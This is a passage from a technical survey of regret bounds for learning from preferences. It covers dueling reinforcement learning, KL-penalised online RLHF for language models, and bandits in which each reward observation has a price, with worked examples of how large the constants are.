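Let u_t be the norm of the difference between the two policies in round t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the u_t over T rounds is at most √(T Σu_t²), so the remaining step is to bound the sum of squares.

Each round multiplies the determinant of V̄_t by 1 + u_t². Since the feature vectors have bounded length, the determinant can grow only about as fast as T^d, so the logarithms of these factors sum to at most about d log T. When u_t is at most 1, u_t² is at most 2 log(1 + u_t²), so the sum of the u_t² is at most of order d log T. Intuitively, a comparison can be very informative only in a direction that earlier comparisons have barely covered, and there are only d independent directions.

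Putting the pieces together gives the theorem for known dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(T) \le (4\kappa\beta_T + 2\alpha)\sqrt{2dT\log\left(1 + \frac{TB}{\kappa d}\right)}.$$

This bound is of order κd√T, up to logarithms and with W and B fixed. One factor of √d comes from the size of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions. Pacchiano and colleagues note that d√T is nearly optimal because it matches known lower bounds for linear bandits.

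The constants are large, though. With ten features, W = B = 1 and 95% confidence, κ is about 5.1. Because W = B = 1, all scores lie between −1 and 1, so the agent can't lose more than 2 per round. The bound, averaged per round, stays above 2 until T reaches about 100 million comparisons.

### When the agent must also learn the environment

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent estimates them from the trajectories it has seen. It adds a further margin for every state and action, which shrinks like 1/√N after N visits. These margins enter both the test for candidates and the choice of the pair, so the agent also explores parts of the environment it knows poorly. With S states and A actions, the regret is of order

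$$\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT},$$

up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − 15δ. For 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, 10 features and κ = 5.1, the three coefficients of √T are about 51, 10,000 and 32,000. Nearly all of this bound comes from learning how the environment behaves and very little from learning what the person wants. (The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives somewhat different rates. The factor S in its rate for known dynamics seems to be the bound on the weights, since the theorem doesn't depend on the number of states.)

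### Why comparisons break the usual argument

In an ordinary linear bandit, the features of the chosen option determine both the loss and what the agent learns. A choice with a large loss is therefore also informative, and the determinant argument limits how often the agent can make such a choice. With comparisons, only the difference between the two trajectories enters the matrix, so an agent that runs the same bad policy twice incurs a large loss but learns almost nothing about the reward.

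The selection rule of Pacchiano and colleagues prevents this by picking the two candidate policies that differ most. The best policy is always among the candidates, so if these two are nearly identical, both are nearly as good as the best.

The posterior sampling algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues draws its two policies independently, so it has no such safeguard. Their proof instead uses Russo and Van Roy's information ratio, which is the square of the expected loss in a round divided by the information gained about the best action. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the expected loss in a round is at most √(Γ × information gained). The total information gained can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the best action, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the regret over T rounds is at most √(Γ × T × initial uncertainty).

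Novoseller and colleagues assume a finite environment and a score that adds up over steps. Their proof uses the linear link, so the agent can use ordinary Bayesian linear regression and no κ appears. Their guarantee was the first for this problem, but it is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the regret after any particular number of rounds.

### Which policy counts as the best?

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first finite-time analysis. It bounds the number of steps and comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Its method uses a dueling bandit algorithm that requires the kind of consistent ranking Yue and colleagues assume for single choices. Later papers disagree about how good these bounds are. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, call them near-optimal, while Pacchiano and colleagues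 say nobody has shown them to be optimal.

Xu, Wang and colleagues also show that there may be no unique optimal policy if the person always prefers the same one of two trajectories. For example, suppose three policies each lead to one of three trajectories with equal probability. The trajectories score 2, 4 and 9 under policy A, 1, 6 and 8 under policy B, and 3, 5 and 7 under policy C, so each policy averages 5. A person who always picks the higher score prefers A's trajectory to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, each in five cases out of nine.

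The circle can remain even when the answers are noisy. With the Bradley–Terry model and these scores, A beats B 50.3% of the time, B beats C 53.0% and C beats A 53.0%. With a linear link, all three would tie, because the win rate would depend only on the average scores. So win rates may not rank policies consistently, even when each trajectory has a hidden score.

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking policies by average score. They prove that, when W and B are at most 1, their regret is equivalent, up to constants, to a version stated in preference probabilities. But they define the probability that one policy beats another by putting the two average scores into the logistic curve, and this isn't the share of duels the policy would actually win. Chen and colleagues use actual win rates and assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. None of A,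 B and C meets that condition, though an equal random mixture of the three does.

### Beyond linear scores

Chen and colleagues drop the linear score and assume only that the true preference function and the true dynamics each belong to a known class of functions. As before, the algorithm builds confidence sets, keeps the policies that could still be the best, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. The complexity measure is now the Eluder dimension of a class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each new value is still uncertain given the earlier ones. A value is uncertain if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs but differ on the new one.

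This dimension replaces the number of features in the determinant argument. It is about d for linear functions, up to a logarithmic factor. For a logistic link it is about dr², where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest, which equals κ/4. The regret bound depends on the square root of the dimension, so it again contains a factor of κ.

Their lower bound uses a reduction from a problem in which the agent runs one policy and gets a rating of 0 or 1 at the end. Given an algorithm that learns from comparisons, we can run the two policies it chooses, collect a rating for each, and report the trajectory with the higher rating as the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss. The algorithm then receives valid preferences with a linear link, so it solves the rating problem. Learning from comparisons therefore can't be easier in general than learning from such ratings, and the lower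 bound for ratings also applies to comparisons. In the linear case, the upper and lower bounds match except for logarithmic factors and a factor of √H in the term that comes from the dynamics.

If the agent runs n trajectories per round and the person compares every pair, the preference part of the regret bound falls by a factor of √n for a given total number of trajectories. The part from the dynamics stays the same, because the extra comparisons give the agent no more data about the environment.

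*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also proves regret of order √T under broad function approximation. The bound depends on a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which is meant to capture both trajectory length and comparative feedback. In linear decision processes, this dimension is of order dH, and the bound also contains the larger of H^(3/2) and 1/κ. Since the paper's κ enters as an inverse, it appears to be the smallest slope itself rather than κ as defined above.

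| Result | Setting | Growth of regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear score, logistic link, known dynamics | κd√T |
| Chen and colleagues, linear case | Linear preferences with d₁ features, dynamics with d₂ features | d₁√T + d₂√(HT) |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear score that adds up over steps, logistic link | √(κd³T) |
| Mao and colleagues, linear case | Linear decision process | dH√T × max(H^(3/2), 1/κ) |

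Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. This is right about the exponent of T, but with ten-step episodes their bound for the linear case is at least 316d√T before constants and logarithms, and it becomes larger when the link function is very flat somewhere.

### Which of these algorithms can be run?

The algorithms of Pacchiano and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues show that the feedback contains enough information for low regret, but nobody has an efficient way to run them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own algorithm and attribute it to scores that depend on the whole trajectory. In the example with ten states, two actions and five steps, a policy has to specify an action for each of 1.6 million possible histories at the last step alone.

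Requiring the score to add up over steps removes this obstacle, but maximising the agent's uncertainty is still intractable even in finite environments, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note. Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last step because the total reward is a sum. The uncertainty is the norm of a feature difference, which isn't a sum. Moving away from the comparison policy in one state may add to the difference or cancel it, depending on what the policy does elsewhere. One could plan separately for each direction in feature space, but the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d.

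Chen and colleagues use "provably efficient" in their title to refer to the number of rounds their algorithm needs, and they call the algorithm computationally inefficient. Mao and colleagues also describe their algorithm as provably efficient, but this alone doesn't show that it can be run.

One practical approach is to reduce the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) put an interface between the person and an existing algorithm that takes numerical rewards. To supply the reward of a trajectory, the person repeatedly compares it with a fixed reference trajectory, and the share of wins gives an estimate of its score relative to the reference. The reference's own score doesn't matter because it shifts every reward equally. The interface skips the comparisons if earlier answers already determine the reward closely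 enough. The algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards. When no score explains the preferences, the paper reduces finding a von Neumann winner to learning in a game.

According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the version with a score needs about κ²d³/ε² queries to find a policy within ε of the best. Comparing trajectories with a fixed reference can take many more comparisons than comparing them with each other. Suppose two trajectories score 3 and 3.1 more than the reference, so they beat it 95.3% and 95.7% of the time. It takes about 37,000 comparisons in total for the gap between these win rates to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two trajectories directly would take about 1,600.

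Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the intractable maximisation with a random draw similar to posterior sampling. They draw the weight vector from a normal distribution around the current estimate that is wider in directions the agent has compared less. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy for these weights, and the agent compares it with the previous round's policy. They prove that the drawn weights are at least as favourable as the most favourable weights in the confidence set with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%. This is enough for the optimism argument to work, but it multiplies part of the bound by about 12.

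Randomisation also increases the bound by a factor of √d, although the dependence on κ improves from κ to √κ. Where the logistic curve is flat, the person's answers are almost certain and therefore less noisy, because the variance of an answer equals the curve's slope. Pacchiano and colleagues treat the noise as equally large everywhere, whereas the newer confidence set accounts for the difference. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(κd³T) is smaller than κd√T whenever κ exceeds d.

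A second version of the algorithm collects trajectories in batches and uses experimental design to pick the most informative comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. Over ten runs, the learned policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The experiment shows that the algorithm can be run, but it did not test whether human answers fit the model, because the simulator's reward function generated the preferences. Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm can also be run in finite environments, because each posterior draw is a complete decision process that standard planning methods can solve.

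All these reductions rely on an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which may need to learn by trial and error in the real environment. The bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues excludes the losses from those trials, because it covers only the regret of the two policies in each comparison.

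## What rates are proved for language models trained online on preferences?

Theorists usually treat a language model's whole answer as a single action. In each round of online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a prompt arrives, the model gives two answers, the feedback source picks the better one, and the developers update the model. This is a contextual bandit, a bandit where the agent sees some context (here, the prompt) before it chooses. The prompts come independently from a fixed distribution, so an answer can't affect the next prompt. This setup leaves out conversations with several turns and tasks with many steps, which *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* lists as future work.

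### The penalised objective

Developers usually penalise the new policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, r for the hidden reward and π_ref for the reference policy. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x))\right].$$

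The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on answers that π_ref rarely gives. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite values of about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT.

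The policy that maximises J has a simple form:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy π⋆_β can give any answer that the reference policy can, but raising an answer's reward by β multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. Regret in this setting is usually the sum of J(π⋆_β) − J(π_t) over the rounds.

### When one answer is much better than another

Bounds for learning from comparisons usually contain κ, the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The inverse slope is 4 at a difference of 0, about 150 at 5 and about 22,000 at 10. A difference of 10 means people prefer the better answer 99.995% of the time, which is plausible for a question with one correct answer.

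If a regret bound is proportional to κ√T, widening the reward range from near 0 to 5 multiplies the number of rounds needed for the same average loss by about 1,400. Widening it to 10 multiplies the number by about 30 million. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound has √κ in place of κ, which reduces these factors to about 38 and 5,500, but the growth is still exponential in the reward range.

Some of this extra data is needed however tight the proof. Two good answers are hard to tell apart when each is compared with a much worse one, as with the fixed reference trajectory of Wang, Liu and Jin. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and the reference policy nearly always gives the first. Separating the other two by two standard errors takes about 36,000 comparisons with the first answer, but only a handful of direct comparisons between them.

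Li and Yan use an example of this kind to prove a lower bound for an optimistic agent that draws one answer from its current policy and the other from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the good answers rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the agent loses at least 0.01 per round for about e^r_max/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. For r_max = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

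Drawing both answers from the current policy can also fail. Li and Yan show this for VPO, an earlier algorithm that is optimistic about each answer's lead over a fixed comparison policy. In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. If the comparison policy gives the best answer, the other two have uncertain leads over it, so VPO favours them. It then compares them with each other and learns nothing about how far they are from the best. With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 1/2 per round for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, this is more than 10²¹ rounds.

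### Replacing the weak opponent

Xie and colleagues (2024), who introduced the exploration algorithm XPO, conjectured that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable, according to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper refutes the conjecture with an algorithm called SE-POPO.

SE-POPO works in intervals. In each one, the second answer comes from a fixed policy called the sampler, and the agent looks for a policy that beats the sampler as often as possible. The optimism bonus applies to this win rate instead of the reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 however wide the reward range is, so the regret in win rates is of order √(dT), up to logarithms and a term from the penalty, with no exponential factor. The agent's new policy becomes the sampler for the next interval.

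Against a weak sampler, an agent can have low regret in win rates but high regret in reward. In the example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, an agent that always gives the second-best answer loses only 0.0003 per round in win rate against the worst answer, but it loses 2 per round in reward. It is still a much better sampler than the one it replaces. More generally, if the best answer almost always beats the sampler's and the agent's win rate is within 0.1 of the best answer's, the agent wins at least about 90% of the time, so its reward is at least about 2.2 higher than the sampler's. Repeatedly replacing the sampler with the improved agent therefore raises the sampler's reward by at least a constant amount each time until it is close to the best.

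At that point, differences in win rate translate into differences in reward at a modest cost. Let y⋆ be the best answer, y the agent's and y′ the sampler's, and let R_max be the width of the reward range. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \le 20\,R_{\max}\left[P(y^\star \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\right].$$

About R_max intervals are enough. The final policy is within ε of the best after on the order of d R_max⁷ log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions.

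R_max⁷ is a large factor. For a range of 10, it is 10 million, whereas e^R_max is only about 22,000. Ignoring all other factors, R_max⁷ improves on e^R_max only when the range exceeds about 22, and on e^(2R_max) only when it exceeds about 7.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that win rates are linear in known features, though an appendix relaxes the linearity assumption. Its penalty weight shrinks faster than 1/√T, so the guarantee applies to the reward itself. But the guarantee covers only the final policy, and doesn't bound the regret from poor answers that the early samplers may give.

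Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, training it for three iterations on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. They used a version of SE-POPO with a shortened bonus because the full bonus required slow sampling, and they prove a similar guarantee for this version.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
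|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no exploration bonus | 72.4% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 |

The same reward model judged the held-out prompts. SE-POPO comes first on both measures, but these differences are nowhere near an exponential saving.

Another of their experiments, which is closer to the theory, compares two ways of collecting data for iterative DPO. One model was trained on comparisons with the initial model's answers, and the other on comparisons between its own answers. After two iterations, both beat the initial model about 87% of the time. The second model's average reward was higher, at −3.35 compared with −4.09, but the win rate against the weak initial model didn't reflect most of that difference.

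Li and Yan bound the losses during learning. Their algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the answer used for comparison improves every round, and the regret counts both answers. The bound is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and grows only polynomially in every other parameter. The exponent is about 0.505 for β = 0.02 and 2/3 for β = 1. Without the penalty, the bound is of order (A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max)√T for A possible answers, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not include prompts and treats every answer as a separate arm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten tokens, so the bound has no practical use for a language model unless answers share information through features.

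Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show one way to get such features. They average the language model's last-layer activations over an answer's tokens and project the result to a fixed number of dimensions. Their exploration bonus is larger for comparisons that differ from past ones in this space. The confidence radius in their theory again contains the inverse slope, which grows exponentially with the reward scale. In training, they replace the radius's multiplier with a value estimated from past comparisons, and the lemma doesn't cover this substitution.

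### Why the penalty allows logarithmic regret

The penalty changes the rate because it makes the objective curved. Without it, an agent that misjudges the difference between two answers by a small amount may pick the wrong one and lose up to that amount. With it, the best policy is a mixture of answers, and J is flat at its maximum, so a small shift in the mixture has only a second-order cost. If the agent plays the best policy π̂ for an estimated reward r̂, then

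$$J(\pi^\star_\beta) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat r - r)^2\right],$$

where the average is over a policy that lies between the two.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. An agent that overestimates the difference in reward by 0.1 gives that answer 75.0% of the time and loses about 0.001. With an error of 0.01, it loses about 0.00001.

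Estimation errors shrink roughly like 1/√t after t rounds, so their squares shrink roughly like 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 200, while 1/t adds up to about 10. Because regret depends on the squared errors, it grows like log T instead of √T. *Greedy Sampling* credits this rate to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which the agent is optimistic and observes numerical rewards directly.

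*Greedy Sampling* obtains the same rate from comparisons, without optimism. In each round, the agent fits a reward estimate to the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, draws one answer from the best policy for that estimate, and draws the second from the reference policy. The agent doesn't need an exploration bonus because the penalty stops it from ruling out any answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy it might play gives each answer at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy.

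The result also holds when no reward function explains the preferences. The benchmark is then a penalised version of the von Neumann winner, and regret is how far the agent's penalised win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half.

However, the regret counts only the first answer. The agent itself chooses to explore very little, but the protocol explores in every round by taking the second answer from the reference policy, which gives the user worse answers. In the example with two answers, J is 0.62 for the best policy and 0.5 for the reference policy. If the regret counted the average of both answers, as in dueling bandits, the agent would lose at least 0.06 per round, or 600 over 10,000 rounds.

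The constants are also much larger than the factor of e^(1/β) in the theorem's statement. The proof for the Bradley–Terry model ends with (4/β)e^(2/β+1), and the proof for general preferences has a factor of about e^(9/β). In simulations with six possible answers, five-dimensional contexts and mostly β = 1, regret grew at about the same rate as for optimistic algorithms but was slightly higher. Further runs used β as low as 1/3, which is still far from the InstructGPT values.

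### Fast rates with other penalties

The proofs for KL rely on the exact formula for the best policy. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that the formula isn't necessary and that any strongly convex penalty works. A strongly convex penalty curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola in every direction.

Their preference model represents each answer by a vector φ of d features. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is μ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where μ is a link function and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. Swapping the answers therefore flips the sign of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂, and the two win probabilities add up to one. The model allows cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

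The proof bounds the gap X between one half and the agent's penalised win rate against its strongest opponent. Let e be the error in the estimate of Θ and D the distance between the agent's policy and that opponent. If the two policies were identical, the first-order error in the win rate would cancel by symmetry, so in general it is at most a constant times eD. Strong convexity implies that D is at most of order √(X/β), because a distant opponent would pay a large penalty unless it also won by a large margin. Up to constants,

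$$X \le e\sqrt{X/\beta} + e^2.$$

Solving for X gives a gap of order e²/β for small β. The gap again depends on the squared error, but this derivation doesn't use a formula for the best policy.

With a logistic link, the regret is at most of order d⁴(log T)²/(βC), and also at most of order d²√(T/C) up to logarithms. C measures how well a known exploration policy covers the feature space, and 1/C is at least d. This policy always generates the second answer, which the regret again excludes. With ten features, the best possible coverage (C = 1/10), β = 1 and a million rounds, the first expression is about 19 million before constants, so the first bound is uninformative at that horizon.

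Lee and colleagues also analyse an agent that explores for a fixed phase and then commits. When Θ has rank at most 2r, its bound is of order √(rT/β)/C². The bound has almost no explicit dependence on d, but it still depends on d through 1/C², which is at least d².

### What happens as the penalty weakens

As β falls, Lee and colleagues' bound changes gradually from (log T)² to √T, whereas the bound in *Greedy Sampling* grows exponentially. Keeping β large avoids the exponential growth but makes the benchmark policy worse. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two answers only 1% of the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The next table shows how often the benchmark policy gives the better answer, how much reward it loses, and the constant from the Bradley–Terry proof.

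| β | Better answer | Reward lost in 10,000 rounds | Constant in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 9,733 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 9,305 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4,001 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 45 | 53 billion |

An agent with no regret at β = 1 gives the worse answer 97% of the time. When the benchmark is close to what people want, the bound is useless for any realistic number of rounds.

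Developers have good reason to use the penalty, since a model trained without it on an imperfect reward estimate can exploit the estimate's errors. But these theorems assume that the true reward is among the candidates, and the benchmark includes the penalty even after the agent has learned the reward exactly.

We can convert one kind of regret into the other. Let p be the reference policy's probability of giving the best answer, which we take to be the same for every prompt. A policy that always gives the best answer pays a penalty of β ln(1/p), and its J can't exceed that of π⋆_β. It follows that

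$$\text{reward regret} \le \text{penalised regret} + \beta T \ln(1/p).$$

For a fixed β, the last term grows linearly in T, so β has to fall as T grows to make it sublinear. If the penalised regret is proportional to 1/β, as in Lee and colleagues' fast bound, the sum is smallest when β is about 1/√T, which makes it of order √T up to logarithms. With the exponential constant from *Greedy Sampling*, β can fall only about as fast as 1/log T, and the sum is of order T/log T. The logarithmic rate cannot hold for unpenalised reward in general, because the best possible worst-case rate for that reward is √T.

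## What changes when each piece of feedback must be asked for or paid for?

The agents described so far get an answer in every round, free of charge. In practice, answers take up people's time or require expensive tests. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is the patient's outcome, and someone has to pay for the tests that measure it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to introduce a bandit in which the agent decides each round whether to look at its reward. It receives the reward either way, but seeing it costs c. If Q_t is 1 when the agent asks in round t and 0 otherwise, the regret is

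$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^\star - \mu(a_t) + c\,Q_t\right)\right].$$

If each request for feedback costs c, an agent that asks in every one of T rounds pays cT, so its regret is linear however well it chooses its actions. To get sublinear regret, it has to ask in a shrinking share of the rounds as T grows, but it can't stop asking altogether, because without any feedback it learns nothing.

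### Why the agent stops asking

If the agent doesn't ask for feedback in one round, it starts the next with the same information and less time to use an answer. So if a question wasn't worth asking before, it isn't worth asking now. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the optimal agent asks for a while and then stops for good.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that an agent loses nothing in expectation by buying all its feedback first and then committing to one arm. For any agent that mixes paid and unpaid rounds, we can move the paid rounds to the front without changing what happens in them, because the agent learns nothing from the unpaid ones. For the remaining rounds, we pick at random one of the arms it would have played unpaid and repeat it, which leaves the expected loss unchanged. The proof requires fixed reward distributions, since otherwise old feedback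 could go out of date.

### What the price does to the rate

Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. When observations are free, the agent loses only Δ each time it pulls the worse arm, so learning which is better adds about 1/Δ to the regret. When each observation costs c, however small Δ is, learning this costs about c/Δ². An agent that doesn't pay to learn and settles on the worse arm loses ΔT over T rounds. These two losses are equal when Δ is about (c/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

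With a price of c = 1 per observation and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the hardest gap between the arms' mean rewards is 0.01. The agent pays for about 10,000 observations and may then lose another 10,000 by committing to the wrong arm. If observations were free, the regret would be about 1,000. Multiplying c by eight doubles the regret and cuts the number of observations to a quarter. The price stops mattering when c falls below about 1/√T, or 0.001 here, because paying for an observation every round then adds no more than the roughly 1,000 the agent would lose anyway.

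Krueger and colleagues take the exponent 2/3 from the theory of partial monitoring, which covers games where the agent sees only part of the outcome. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, prove a lower bound of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3), which also settles the dependence on the price. They match it with a simple method called Fixed-N. Take an ordinary bandit algorithm with regret of at most K√n after n rounds, let it see its first n rewards, and then stop paying. The total is at most

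$$cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest at n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). With K = c = 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks 6,300 questions and the bound is about 18,900.

This bound assumes that the average loss doesn't rise after the agent stops asking. Tucker and colleagues state that UCB, the standard optimistic algorithm, satisfies this assumption, but UCB can violate it. UCB occasionally retries bad arms, and if the observations stop just as it is about to retry one, its estimates freeze and it plays that arm forever. The agent can avoid this by committing to the arm it played in a randomly chosen earlier round, as in the conversion from low regret to a final policy.

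Schur and colleagues prove that with k arms of equal price c, the best achievable regret is of order (ck)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The Fixed-N bound also gives a factor of k^(1/3) when used with a good ordinary algorithm, for which K is about √k, although they present this factor as an improvement on k^(2/3) in the earlier work. Their more useful advance concerns prices that differ between arms. When the arms are unrelated, the sum of the prices replaces ck. When similar arms have similar rewards, the agent can learn about an expensive arm by paying for cheaper ones nearby. In their simulations of such a case, their algorithm's regret barely rose as the highest price increased, while Fixed-N's kept growing.

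Regret also has a logarithmic lower bound when the gaps between arms are fixed. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and noise of variance 1, regret must eventually grow at least as fast as 20 ln T if observations are free and 420 ln T if each costs 1. Nearly half of the 420 ln T comes from paying to observe the best arm, which an ordinary agent observes for free whenever it plays that arm.

The exponent stays at 2/3 in a harder version of the problem, where losses may change from round to round and the agent can pay to see the loss of any arm, including arms it didn't play. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) credits this result to Seldin and colleagues. With d-dimensional contexts and K arms, *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a term of order (cKd)^(1/3)T^(2/3) and shows it is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

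### How the agent decides when to ask

An agent can't use optimism to decide when to pay for feedback. Under every reward function in the confidence set, playing an arm and observing its reward is worse by the query cost c than playing the same arm without observing. An optimistic agent would therefore never pay to observe, and neither would one that uses posterior sampling. Krueger and colleagues add that evaluating one query at a time doesn't work either. A single answer rarely changes which arm looks best, so its value seems to be zero and the agent stops querying too early.

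Their heuristic estimates how many consecutive answers it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The agent asks for feedback when the total price of those answers is less than a multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. They tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with prices of 2 and 50. Rewards were 0 or 1, so one question at the higher price cost as much as fifty rounds could earn. The heuristic did not quite beat the best of its rivals at either price, but it coped better than they did with the change in price.

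Tucker and colleagues use a stopping rule with a proof. The agent stops once it knows which arm is best, or once no other arm can be better than its current choice by more than

$$w = \left(\frac{8c\ln(2kT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For two arms, c = 1, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, w is about 0.22. The agent may knowingly settle for an arm that wins 50% of the time when the other might win 70%, because finding out could cost more than the difference is worth. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, their heuristic committed earlier but picked the wrong arm more often. These wrong picks did little damage when the gap between the arms was small or the horizon was short, and more otherwise.

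Contexts change the problem of when to stop asking, because an unfamiliar case can make a question worthwhile after a series of familiar ones. Tucker and colleagues propose asking whenever the answer would lower an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than c. They replayed data from Yahoo's front page, where the agent picks one of 20 articles for each visitor. With this rule, the agent earned about as much, after paying for its labels, as a linear model trained on all the data for free. They don't prove a regret bound for the rule.

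### Explore first, then ask

In a decision process, the agent doesn't have to pay to see how its actions change the state. Krueger and colleagues point out that it may therefore be best to learn these transitions first and use them to decide which rewards to ask about. Some rewards are never worth asking about. For example, the opening position in chess occurs once in every game whatever the player does, so its reward can't affect which policy is best.

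Krueger and colleagues tested several query rules in small environments over 4,096 episodes. Rules that estimated the value of each reward separately did better in a corridor where the agent couldn't avoid most states, but they asked too often in a corridor with a reward only at the end. When each question carried a large penalty in that second corridor, never asking did remarkably well, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic about rewards. The tests were preliminary, and the researchers warn against treating them as a rigorous comparison.

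Kong and Yang (2023) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*. Their agent first explores without a reward, choosing policies that lead to states and actions it has rarely tried. It then selects some of the state–action pairs it has collected and asks a teacher whether each action was good or bad. Finally, it plans with the recorded transitions and the learned reward, without interacting further with the environment.

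The agent selects its questions using a known class F of functions that might describe the teacher, where f(z) is the probability that the teacher calls the pair z good. It repeatedly adds to its list the pair with the largest disagreement between any two functions in F that nearly agree on all the pairs already selected. The selection doesn't depend on the teacher's answers, so the teacher can answer the whole list in one sitting.

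The theorem assumes that the true response function f⋆ belongs to F and that f⋆(z) differs from 1/2 by more than a margin Δ for every pair z. The true reward is defined as 1 if the teacher is more likely to say "good" than "bad", and 0 otherwise. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time on every pair gives Δ = 0.3.

Let D be the complexity of F, which is of order d for linear and logistic functions with d features. After N questions, the largest remaining disagreement is at most about D/√N. Once this is below Δ, the fitted function lies on the correct side of 1/2 for every pair in the pool. This takes about D²/Δ² questions for each of the H steps in an episode, so up to logarithms the total is

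$$\frac{H D^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For ten steps and D = 10, with constants set to one, the theorem's bound is about 11,000 questions for a teacher who is right 80% of the time and 400,000 for one who is right 55% of the time. The paper's abstract omits the theorem's 1/Δ² factor.

The target accuracy ε doesn't appear in this bound because the reward takes only two values. Once every label is correct, there is no error left to reduce. The assumption that makes this possible is demanding, since a single pair on which the teacher is evenly split makes Δ zero and the bound infinite. (Kong and Yang discuss a weaker noise assumption in an appendix.)

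The bound is also useful only if there are few features. With 100 states, 10 actions and a separate parameter for each state-action pair, D is about 1,000 and the bound for the better teacher is about 110 million questions. Asking 1/Δ² times about each pair at each step and taking the majority answer would take about 110,000 questions, ignoring logarithms.

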